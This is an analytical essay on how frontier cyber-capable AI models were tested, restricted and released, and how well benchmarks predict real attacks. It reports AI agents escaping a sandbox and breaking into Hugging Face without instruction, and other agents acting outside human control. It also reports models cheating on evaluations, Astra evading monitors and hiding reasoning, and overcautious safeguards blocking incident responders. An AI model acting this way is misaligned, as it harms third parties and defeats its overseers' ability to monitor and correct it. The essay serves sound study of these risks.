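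Some larger training runs stayed on hold for longer. On August 28 OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement learning run after putting new safety and security requirements in place, though it continued to hold back some smaller experiments. The runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra, not the one launched in September. OpenAI therefore resumed training a successor four days before it announced that Astra itself was Critical. It had earlier described its smaller runs as a way to gather evidence of alignment before going further, but when it announced the restart, it cited the new requirements and no results from those runs.

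### The launch and what followed

On September 1 OpenAI said that Astra met the Critical threshold, having previously said only that it could not rule this out. It also announced that Astra would be available soon and that its safeguards were sufficient under the Preparedness Framework. A small group of "alpha testers" would be the first to use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. Forlini reports that these included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name them, whereas Anthropic had named its main partners in April.

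OpenAI held these functions back because they could help attackers as well as defenders, the same concern Anthropic had. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work. OpenAI planned to watch how the testers used Astra and then extend access through Daybreak Blue.

The launch on September 3 began with a limited set of business customers, including members of Daybreak. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Daybreak customers could at first use Astra for common defensive tasks but not to develop exploits. The system card also says that the first Daybreak organisations started with the full production safeguards. OpenAI launched the model gradually partly because of cyber risk and partly because it needed time to add computing capacity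 for a very large model.

That first restricted phase was short. Notebookcheck reported that the rollout had reached subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, a paid consumer plan, by the day after launch. They could use Astra in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and in Work, an agent for longer jobs, but not in ordinary chat. These consumers therefore first used Astra as an agent, where the danger of unauthorised action is greatest.

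On September 29, OpenAI added a section to Astra's system card on "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. On November 5 it introduced GPT-6 Cyber for approved defenders, so the most specialised cyber abilities were still restricted two months after the general launch. OpenAI had also promised on launch day, in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, to spend $1 billion on subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services.

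### What OpenAI showed in 27 days

The delay included an earlier pause in training and the 27 days between August 7 and September 3, when OpenAI had to show that a model it suspected of being Critical was safe to sell.

OpenAI's further tests made Astra's release harder to justify. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of building exploits from known flaws, but its training data might have included some of those flaws. OpenAI therefore tested it on 20 newer flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days during the test. Together with the browser and operating-system attacks, these results settled the question that OpenAI had left open in August. The decision to release then depended on the safeguards and on Astra's own behaviour.

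OpenAI and four outside red-teaming companies tested the safeguards by attacking them. The outside testers could see which layer of protection had blocked them, which ordinary users cannot, but none found a jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's internal searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits. OpenAI added fixes but was still testing them against new and adapted attacks when it published the system card.

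OpenAI also reported that Astra kept to its limits better than Sol. In a honeypot test, which places a tempting forbidden target near the agent's task, Sol went for the target in 56% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI then simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as with Sol. Much of the work behind these improvements must have been done before August, because OpenAI credits changes that go back to pre-training, the first phase of building a model. In 27 days, the company could mainly add measurement, monitoring and tighter controls.

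One published result counted against releasing Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) warned that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol because it was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the company's monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI replied that this happened mostly when testers told the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. That reply is fair if the alignment results hold up outside the tests, but if they don't, the main backup is monitoring, which works less well on Astra.

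OpenAI did not publish a standard that these results had to meet. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on an internal report, and the public received a summary that left out details attackers might use. The public also had little time to object, since the Critical finding appeared two days before launch and the full system card on launch day. On September 9, OpenAI revised the card to explain how its honeypot test related to Astra's training and to add a warning that an absence of observed failures did not establish reliability. Both additions affect how much weight the test deserves, but they came after the rollout had reached consumers.

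OpenAI had earlier submitted Astra to the US government for review under a voluntary agreement whose details are not public. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declined to describe the process when Forlini and other reporters asked. The review may have been thorough, but it gives outsiders little evidence they can assess.

### How the two paths differed

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra was closer to Anthropic's June release of Fable 5 than to its earlier restricted release of Mythos, the comparison made in Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Astra and Fable 5 were both released with some functions withheld, whereas Anthropic had restricted access to the whole Mythos model.

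| | Mythos Preview, April 7 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 9 | Astra, September 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company withheld | The whole model | Most help with cybersecurity, biology and chemistry | Advanced cybersecurity work |
| Who could use it | 11 named partners and more than 40 other organisations | Glasswing partners, for cybersecurity | A small group of unnamed testers |
| How long the limits lasted | No general release, but a similar public model after 63 days | Cyber functions still required approval in October | The specialised GPT-6 Cyber still required approval in November |
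| Main published evidence | Zero-days the model had found, some with full details | Red-teaming of the safeguards and an automated alignment assessment | Exploit tests, red-teaming, and tests of alignment and monitoring |

Withholding a whole model protects the public even if every classifier fails, as long as the approved users are careful and nobody steals the model. But it also keeps everyone else from using the model for medicine, ordinary programming and other harmless work. Withholding only certain functions preserves most of these uses, but protection then depends on the classifiers. Fable 5 and Astra both launched with deliberately overcautious safeguards, which allowed an earlier release but meant more refusals for legitimate users.

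The two companies also kept their models in restricted live access for very different lengths of time. Outside defenders used Mythos-class models for more than nine weeks before the public got one. Astra's users at that stage were mostly OpenAI's own staff, because the general rollout began within days of the first outside access that OpenAI announced. OpenAI had run restricted programmes since the spring, but with weaker models.

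More time in a restricted stage is useful only if the developer learns from it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it cited Glasswing as proof that the models benefit defenders. Its announcement did not report how often the agents had acted outside their scope on partners' systems, or whether anyone had misused an account. OpenAI's shorter stage affected the product more directly. The company based Astra's external misalignment monitor on the one it had used with its own staff and drew on their coding tasks for its simulation, though it cautioned that internal work differs from customers' work.

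## Four views on how cyber-capable models should be released

Anthropic and OpenAI both released their most permissive hacking models only to selected defenders, but they disagreed about how many defenders should have access and how soon. Some security researchers and advocates of open models think that restricting access does little good and sometimes hurts the defenders it is meant to help. A coalition of nonprofits thinks the companies should stop developing more advanced models until they can control them.

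Several of these parties have a commercial stake in how these models are released. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, and Hugging Face's business depends on open ones.

### A small group of defenders first

Anthropic argues that giving a model first to the people who maintain widely used software lets them fix many flaws before attackers have anything comparable. Finding and exploiting a serious software flaw used to take rare expertise, but Anthropic concluded in April that its models could do it better than all but the most skilled people. The software that everyone depends on is also full of old flaws. Mythos Preview found one that had been in FFmpeg, which countless programs use to handle video, for 16 years. Automated tools had run the line of code containing the flaw five million times without detecting it.

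The group can start small because a few organisations maintain code that many others use. When FFmpeg's maintainers fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people without access to Mythos. But each extra account is another that someone could steal or misuse. The first 50 organisations should therefore add much more protection relative to the risk than the next 5,000. When Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, it estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

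People outside the company also found this persuasive. On the day of the April announcement, the independent software developer Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the restriction "sounds necessary to me".

Anthropic always meant to enlarge the group. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company predicted that many competitors would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Anthropic intended the restriction to allow time for patching software and building safeguards strong enough for a public release.

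The first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking, reporting and patching them became the slow part of the work. On June 2, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built robust enough safeguards. It released Fable 5 to the public a week later, which suggests that a restricted stage meant to last until safeguards are ready can end suddenly.

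By August Anthropic had found a way to help more defenders without giving them direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from users who can prompt the model directly and try to steer it. Claude Security customers can instead have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches. They can't ask it for an exploit, and a person has to approve every patch. This improves on choosing between full access and none, though a list of unpatched flaws in a popular open-source library would also be useful to an attacker. The approach works best if Anthropic can tell whose code a customer is scanning.

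Anthropic still keeps direct access narrow. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted organisations can use that model.

### Many verified defenders, quickly

OpenAI responded in the same month as the Glasswing announcement with *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan introduced by its head of national security policy, Sasha Baker. The plan proposes "controlled acceleration", which means giving advanced models to trusted defenders of every kind as fast as possible, with controls that become stricter as the models become more powerful or permissive. It rejects both limiting these models to "a very small number of approved partners" and releasing them without restrictions.

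Advocates of fast release argue that attackers will not wait. Criminals already use ordinary models to write phishing messages and malware, and they don't need the best ones to do damage. OpenAI expects advanced cyber abilities to spread around the world almost regardless of what any American company does. If so, a developer's lead is temporary, and the developer should use it to equip as many defenders as possible while it lasts.

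OpenAI also has a different view of who needs help. Its plan mentions hospitals, school districts, water utilities and local governments, many of which run old software and install patches irregularly. Anthropic's partners can fix a flaw in a widely used program, but the fix doesn't protect a hospital that never installs it or whose equipment is too old to receive patches, so someone has to defend those systems in place.

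OpenAI proposes to use rules to decide which defenders get access. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company argues that it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wants to use clear criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate the decisions over time. People who want more permissive models must accept more obligations, including legal attestations, monitoring and reporting of abuse. If the risk rises after launch, OpenAI can block more requests, cut quotas or move users to a lower tier.

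Knowing who the user is matters because a request often reveals little about their intent. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". That person might plan to patch the code or to break into a system that runs it. A classifier that uses only the request must either block some defenders or help some attackers. One that also uses information about the user might do better.

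Verifying a person's identity does not establish what they intend. OpenAI also hopes to reach small organisations through intermediaries such as security vendors and companies that manage other organisations' computers. TechInformed points out that this makes the intermediaries responsible for much of the oversight. It cites a report in which 26% of detected threats were abuse of remote-management tools, the kind that companies managing other organisations' computers rely on.

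The larger gap in the April plan is that it deals almost entirely with misuse. Three months later, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face without any customer asking them to.

The two companies' practices have become more similar, with Anthropic adopting access tiers and OpenAI limiting Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group at first. But Anthropic still needs a reason to give a defender access, whereas OpenAI gives access by default unless it has a reason to refuse.

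### Against gating

AI companies decide which defenders get the best tools, whichever default they choose. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described this in June as a new centre of power in the security industry. Critics of gating object to that power and doubt that gating keeps much from attackers.

The best-known argument against relying on withholding a model came within weeks of the Mythos announcement. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE, describes a test of small, cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. They recovered much of the same analysis. Fort concluded that the advantage lies much more in the system that experts build around a model than in the model itself. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* quotes his comparison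 between one brilliant detective, who has to guess where to look, and a thousand adequate ones, who can search everywhere. If he is right, a developer who withholds a model withholds only part of what produces the capability, and perhaps not the most important part.

Fort's experiment was widely cited, including by the security expert Bruce Schneier, but it tested less than the comparison suggests. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the small models had been told which code to examine and what sort of flaw to look for. Searching a whole operating system without such hints is much harder. Fort replied on LessWrong, where the essay was also posted, that these were toy experiments, and that AISLE's real record of finding zero-days in well-defended software such as curl and OpenSSL matched and sometimes beat Mythos's.

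That reply supports his claim about systems, but it makes the comparison less relevant to misuse, because AISLE has security experts who can build such a system. Mythos Preview found nearly all of the flaws it reported without human guidance, and Anthropic worried that people without expertise could therefore use it to find flaws too. The Decoder also reports that Fort's findings do not show whether Mythos is better at building usable exploits, which attackers need most.

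The critics' second argument is that safeguards can lock out defenders. After the July break-in, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests, which contained large quantities of real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the safeguards could not tell an incident responder from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the attacker's data and any stolen passwords inside the company. SC Media quotes its advice to other defenders to have a capable model of their own vetted and ready before an incident.

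Security professionals drew different lessons. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Randolph Barr, head of security at Cequence Security, stressed the asymmetry between an attacking agent with no usage restrictions and a victim whose own investigation was blocked. Diana Kelley, who holds the same post at Noma Security, complained that no leading developer offered legitimate incident responders a verified way around safeguards, though she did not object to the safeguards themselves. OpenAI's trusted access programme, which had existed since February, is supposed to do something very similar, so Kelley's point is perhaps best read as a demand for access that works during an emergency.

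The AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng went further in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a July letter to readers. He noted that a closed model had carried out the attack, other closed models had failed to help, and an open one had assisted the defence. Ng accepts that models should refuse clearly criminal requests, but he compares a model to a hammer, whose safety depends more on the user than on the manufacturer. He suspects that some warnings about open models are attempts to win regulation that would hurt competitors. He thinks open models have almost caught up with closed ones anyway.

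One incident cannot support all of that. It is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct a defender when help is most needed. It is much weaker evidence of what criminals would do with an equally strong open model, because the attackers were agents in OpenAI's own test.

Hugging Face had made a broader case in April, before it was attacked. In its *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), Margaret Mitchell, Yacine Jernite and Clem Delangue divide software defence into detecting a flaw, verifying it, coordinating a response and spreading the patch. With closed software, one vendor does all four, and nobody else can step in if that vendor is slow or mistaken. An open community can share the work. Closed code also hides less than it used to, because AI is getting better at working out what a program does without the source code.

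Mitchell and her colleagues also address the danger that the agent will act without permission, which is missing from most arguments for openness. They advise against full autonomy and say an organisation should decide in advance which types of action an agent may take, with people approving certain steps. They argue that human approval means little if the person cannot see what the agent did and why, and that open tools with readable logs make this easier to see. An organisation could impose similar limits on a closed model, but it would have to rely more on the vendor's account of what happened inside.

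The main drawback of open weights is that a developer cannot take them back. OpenAI can ban an account or tighten a classifier the day after it discovers abuse, but someone who has downloaded a model can remove its refusals and run it without monitoring.

### No further development until control works

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The halt would last until the companies can address the risks (Slashdot, *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models*, 2026).

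Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) starts with harm that has already occurred. Hundreds of OpenAI agents got out of a supposedly protected environment in July, and the company noticed only days later. The complaint also lists several other incidents in which agents acted without human control, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs argue that the companies do not fully understand how their systems work and have no reliable way of controlling them. They also argue that the same failures will do more damage later, because today's frontier systems are "the least capable they will ever be".

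Much of the plaintiffs' evidence about future danger comes from the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Two days before the suit, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs think it is absurd for companies to believe such things and keep developing AI. Swenson quotes their complaint that no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products "as inevitable".

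This position makes a serious point that the other three largely overlook, which is that a model can do harm before it is released. Anthropic, OpenAI and the advocates of openness mostly argue about who should receive a model once it exists, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in a test. Neither perfect customer vetting nor a longer period of restricted release would have made a difference.

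Others support milder versions of this view. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that Florida's attorney general asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing models without guardrails from a third party. J.B. Branch, who directs federal AI policy at Public Citizen, complained in August that AI companies had fought regulation and then called for help with dangers they had helped to create. Swenson notes that some chief executives of AI companies have also backed slowing down so that safety measures can catch up. OpenAI paused its largest training run in August. But Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that in late July, days after the break-in became public, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington to press for a speedy rollout of the company's latest model.

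A complete halt has two practical problems. First, testing whether a sandbox can hold a very capable agent eventually requires putting one in it, so any rule that allowed the halt to end would have to permit some dangerous testing. Second, an order against five American companies would not bind Z.ai, whose model Hugging Face used in July. Anthropic raises a similar objection to pausing unilaterally.

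### The questions that divide them

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how much risk a company may impose on people who never agreed to it. Most of the rest depend on six questions:

- Do test results predict real harm? Anthropic took the zero-days that Mythos Preview found as sufficient reason to withhold it. Fort thinks such results depend heavily on the system around the model.
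- Can developers contain dangerous tests? OpenAI tightened its rules after July and continued. The plaintiffs in California see no sign that any company can do this reliably.
- Do agents keep to their authorised scope? Hugging Face would rather not rely on this, and advises limiting the agent's actions in advance.
- Do vetting and safeguards stop misuse? OpenAI's access tiers are pointless if criminals can easily pass the checks or jailbreak the public version.
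- Does delay help defenders? The answer depends on how quickly people install patches and how soon attackers get a comparable model.
- Who should decide? Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run projects like Glasswing. OpenAI wants objective criteria, Hugging Face wants organisations to control their own tools, and the plaintiffs have gone to a judge. Evidence can settle only part of this, for instance whether companies have judged their own models well so far.

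Anthropic's case for a small first group would fail if the head start proved worthless. This could happen if partners find flaws faster than anyone can repair them, or if attackers already have something nearly as good. The case would also be weaker if tests greatly exaggerate what a model can do in a real attack, because thousands of defenders would then be excluded for very little benefit.

OpenAI's approach is most vulnerable to evidence that vetting and safeguards fail. If criminals regularly obtain approved accounts, every expansion of access also helps some attackers. Evidence that agents often act outside their assigned scope would be just as damaging, because even honest, careful users would then add to the danger, and OpenAI wants to give access to a great many such users.

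The case against gating would be weakest if closed models stayed well ahead at building working attacks and safeguards kept this ability from most criminals. Gating would then provide real protection, and the July lockout would be a reason to fix trusted access rather than abandon it. If the lead is only a few months and defenders get little done in that time, the critics are largely right about gating, but that wouldn't necessarily make it wise to publish the weights of every future model.

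The plaintiffs' argument would be much weaker if developers could show, with their most capable agents, that tests stay contained and agents stay within scope. Whatever the test results, the plaintiffs' proposed halt could also fail if developers beyond the court's reach will build equally dangerous models within months. Stopping five companies would then deprive defenders of their head start and leave much of the danger in place.

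## How well test results predict real attacks

Developers and outside evaluators test cyber-capable agents in four main ways: capture-the-flag tasks, exploit-building benchmarks, cyber ranges, and attacks on real software in a laboratory. Each kind of test leaves out some part of a real attack. The strongest models now pass most of the easier tests, so the main uncertainty is how they would perform against well-defended targets. Few tests cover such targets, and their results are mixed.

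### Capture-the-flag tasks

In a capture-the-flag task, the agent has to break into a small, self-contained system and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. These tasks are cheap to run and easy to score. But each one tests only a skill or two, and the designer has planted a weakness, so the agent can assume there is a way in. A real intruder has to combine many skills on a network that may have no usable weakness.

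Until recently, these tasks were a good measure of progress. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI also measures tasks by how long they would take a human expert. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of task the best models could finish with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by so much that AISI could no longer measure their limits properly. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks, which would take an expert 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt.

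Evaluators call a test saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish between them. Anthropic began its cyber testing in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that Mythos Preview had essentially saturated Cybench little more than a year later. OpenAI has retired its own capture-the-flag set for the same reason. A low score on these tasks is still good evidence that a model is weak, but a perfect score doesn't show how well the model would do in an attack on a company.

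### Benchmarks for building exploits

Exploit-building benchmarks test whether an agent can turn a known flaw into a working attack. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The agent gets the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. It earns partial credit for intermediate results and full credit for running its own code. The benchmark doesn't test whether the agent can find the flaw itself, and it covers only one component of the browser.

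Astra's 100% on ExploitBench is less decisive than it sounds, partly because OpenAI gave full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeded. A model that failed four times out of five on every flaw could also score 100%. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports individual runs as well, and the model built full exploits in 222 of 410 (54%). Because the two figures count success differently, they don't show which model is better.

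OpenAI also worried about contamination, where a model has seen a test's answers, or something close to them, during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw in the same software and used that instead. Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's 20 newer flaws suggests that memory does not explain most of the improvement, but that set is small and covers only V8.

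SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how programs behave without their source code. Its designers wrote the 19 underlying programs privately to prevent contamination. Given four tries at each challenge, Astra solved 99.2% and Sol 68.7%. Even a benchmark free of contamination can evidently be nearly saturated the first time a developer reports it.

Scores also depend on which protections the testers leave on. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos 5.1 built a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials (98%). The testers gave it crashes that an earlier model had discovered, and it attacked Firefox's JavaScript engine without the usual sandbox. In another Anthropic test, the model attacks fully patched builds of open-source software with no hints about where a flaw might be. Mythos 5.1 found at least a crash in 78.7% of trials, but it reached the top grade, control over what the program does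 next, on only 17 of roughly 830 targets. Some of those programs may contain no flaw that would allow it. Even so, someone who saw only the Firefox result would expect far more success against patched software than Anthropic found.

The same test separates finding flaws from exploiting them. Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 and the weaker Claude Opus 5 all scored between 78.7% and 80% on finding flaws, but they reached the top grade 17, 13 and 4 times respectively. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and judged the model a large advance in building exploits but possibly a smaller one in finding flaws.

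Results on real software support that judgement. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws published in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had given its partners up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much computing. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

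Cheating is another source of error. In July AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. ExploitGym, which OpenAI and Anthropic both use, uses an AI judge to try to catch one form of cheating by checking whether the agent exploited the intended flaw. In Anthropic's runs, the judge was the same model that was being tested.

### Cyber ranges

AISI's corporate range is called The Last Ones, and its industrial range is called Cooling Tower. The attack in The Last Ones has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. The agent starts with a foothold inside the network, so The Last Ones does not test whether it could have broken in.

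In AISI's April results, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the part made up of ordinary computers, so AISI learned little about whether it could attack industrial equipment. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish The Last Ones, in 2 of 10 runs, and that it also failed at Cooling Tower.

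Within weeks, AISI had tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower, a range no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The table gives a 95% confidence interval for each result, which shows the true success rates reasonably compatible with it.

| Model | The Last Ones | 95% interval | Cooling Tower | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
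| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

### What ten runs can establish

The intervals are wide because each is based on only ten runs. A model with a true success rate of 7% would still complete three or more runs in about one of every 40 sets of ten, and a model with a true rate of 65% would complete three or fewer about as rarely. Three successes in ten runs are therefore reasonably consistent with any true rate between 7% and 65%.

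Ten runs are too few to rank two similar models. If two models each had a 25% chance of success on every run, their ten-run scores would differ in about four out of five comparisons. AISI would need roughly 300 runs of each model to reliably distinguish a true success rate of 30% from one of 20%. Later in May, AISI listed GPT-5.5 at 3 of 10 on The Last Ones instead of 2, a difference chance could easily produce.

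Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) used the scores of 3 and 2, along with capture-the-flag results, to report that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview and that defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. The comparison was weakened by the small number of runs. Epoch AI also points out that some early tests used a version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, whereas Anthropic had given its Glasswing partners a stronger one. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, which provide much more data than a single range, and put the stronger version about seven months ahead of the earlier trend and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. The 90% interval for Mythos Preview still ran from 3 to 13 months.

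Ten runs can show that an attack is possible, because a single complete run proves that the model can carry out all 32 steps. For an attacker who can keep trying, that may be enough. At a success rate of 30%, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. Even at 7%, the bottom of the interval, the chance is about even. These figures assume that a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker, which is true in AISI's ranges but often false on a real network.

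The intervals also cover only chance differences between runs of the same test. They do not account for the effect of a bigger budget or for the differences between the range and a real company, which are probably more important. AISI capped each run at 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model processes, and expected Mythos Preview would have done better with more.

### Networks with defences

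AISI said in April that the main differences between its ranges and real targets were that the ranges had no active defenders and little defensive software, and that the agent was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI planned to add monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, but in July it still described its ranges as lacking these features. Even Zero Energy, which had stronger security controls, had no security team watching.

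Other evidence suggests that these agents are weak at avoiding detection. In March 2026, before Mythos Preview, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre observed that attacks by current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI. In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) introduced a set of ranges with defensive software on the target machines. The best agents got past this software in some tasks, but they left warning signs, and their results varied widely between runs. The paper concluded that they were still far from reliable at complete attacks.

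Astra seems little better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection. On Irregular's evasion tasks, which test this skill separately, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 51% and Astra 52%. On Irregular's simulated network attacks, Astra averaged 100%, up from 94%. The set of tasks is small, but the results suggest that a model can become better at breaking in without becoming much stealthier. If so, results from undefended ranges overstate the danger to an organisation that watches its network closely and can respond within hours.

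Test results may be quite accurate for organisations that don't monitor their networks closely. Many small organisations have nobody watching the network at night, and some have nobody watching at all. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them. Many real targets fit that description. An easily detected attack can also succeed against a defended network if it finishes before anyone reacts.

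AISI has some evidence from a defended system that it did not build as a test. Its engineers used several frontier models to look for weaknesses in a staging copy of AISI's research platform, which had the same detection systems and defences as the live version. Every model found problems worth fixing, and nobody had planted them. However, finding a weakness for the system's owner is easier than exploiting it unnoticed.

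### Real software in a laboratory

Expert-supervised tests let the agent look for unknown flaws in real products. In OpenAI's browser and operating-system tests, the experts gave Astra no ideas, but it could run up to 64 subagents (further agents that work on parts of the job).

The browser attack took 41 hours, including the 12 spent adapting it to the official release. Opening a single file in the browser then let Astra run commands on the computer, outside the browser's sandbox. The operating-system attack took less than 12 hours and gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

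These results are stronger evidence than a benchmark score because the flaws were new and the software was real. But an intruder would also have to persuade somebody to open the file, or get an account on the machine, and then reach something valuable without being caught. OpenAI also reported two successes without saying how many targets Astra attempted, so the results show that such attacks are possible but not how often Astra would succeed against other software.

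Irregular reported both successes and failures. Its FrontierCyber suite consists of challenges on commercial products with no planted flaws. Irregular sorted the challenges into four tiers by expected difficulty.

| FrontierCyber tier | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0 | 0 |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved | 86 solved |

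Astra's successes were serious. In one, it found a zero-day in a widely used open-source database that let anyone with network access to the server run commands on it. But some of the suite's conditions are easier than those a real attacker would face. When Astra took control of a common browser's JavaScript engine, Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so the attack alone would not have worked against an ordinary installation.

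Irregular's other results show a similar improvement. CyScenarioBench has ten long attack scenarios that require planning and recovery from mistakes. Astra solved nine of them at least once, and its average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for Sol. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had averaged 36.7% in June. Irregular also estimated that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol. Lower costs let criminals attack more targets even when the model's best performance stays the same.

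### What counts as hardened

OpenAI reported working attacks on a "hardened" browser and operating system, while Irregular reported no success against "fully hardened" targets. These results can both be true because the targets and the amount of help differed. OpenAI gave Astra web access, dozens of subagents and many hours on each target. Irregular ran its tests without access to the public internet and has not published how long Astra had for each one. Astra might have solved an Elite challenge with OpenAI's set-up, or failed against the browser OpenAI tested with Irregular's.

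The Elite result is also weaker evidence than it appears. Even if the seven challenges are typical of the best-defended systems, solving none of them is compatible with a true success rate of up to 41%. They may not be typical, and the tiers are only a rough guide to what an AI finds difficult, since Astra solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones.

The word "hardened" can also mean anything from a current product with its standard protections switched on to a system that specialists have stripped down and locked down further. A popular browser is hardened in the first sense, because its developers have spent years making it difficult to attack. Irregular does not define "fully hardened" in its report, but presumably means something closer to the second.

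This matters because OpenAI's Critical threshold depends on what a model can do to "hardened" targets. In its September announcement, OpenAI paraphrased the first condition as finding and exploiting flaws in "many well-protected systems". On that reading, its own tests and Irregular's zero-days in browsers, phones and databases make a good case that Astra qualifies. If OpenAI had read "hardened" as "fully hardened", Irregular's results would have supported leaving Astra at High, which has weaker requirements. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, but its framework would probably have allowed either.

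Anthropic defines its risk levels differently and reached a different result for its own model. Its compliance framework has two tiers for cyber offence. Tier 1 covers models that give meaningful help with known methods but still need people for large operations. Tier 2 covers models that can run whole operations alone, develop new kinds of attack and adapt to stay inside a network. In September, two days before Astra's launch, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 but said it was getting closer to Tier 2. Mythos 5.1 may be the weaker model, but Tier 2 also seems harder to reach than OpenAI's Critical level. The first condition for Critical requires a model to find new flaws in many systems, which it could do without inventing a new kind of attack.

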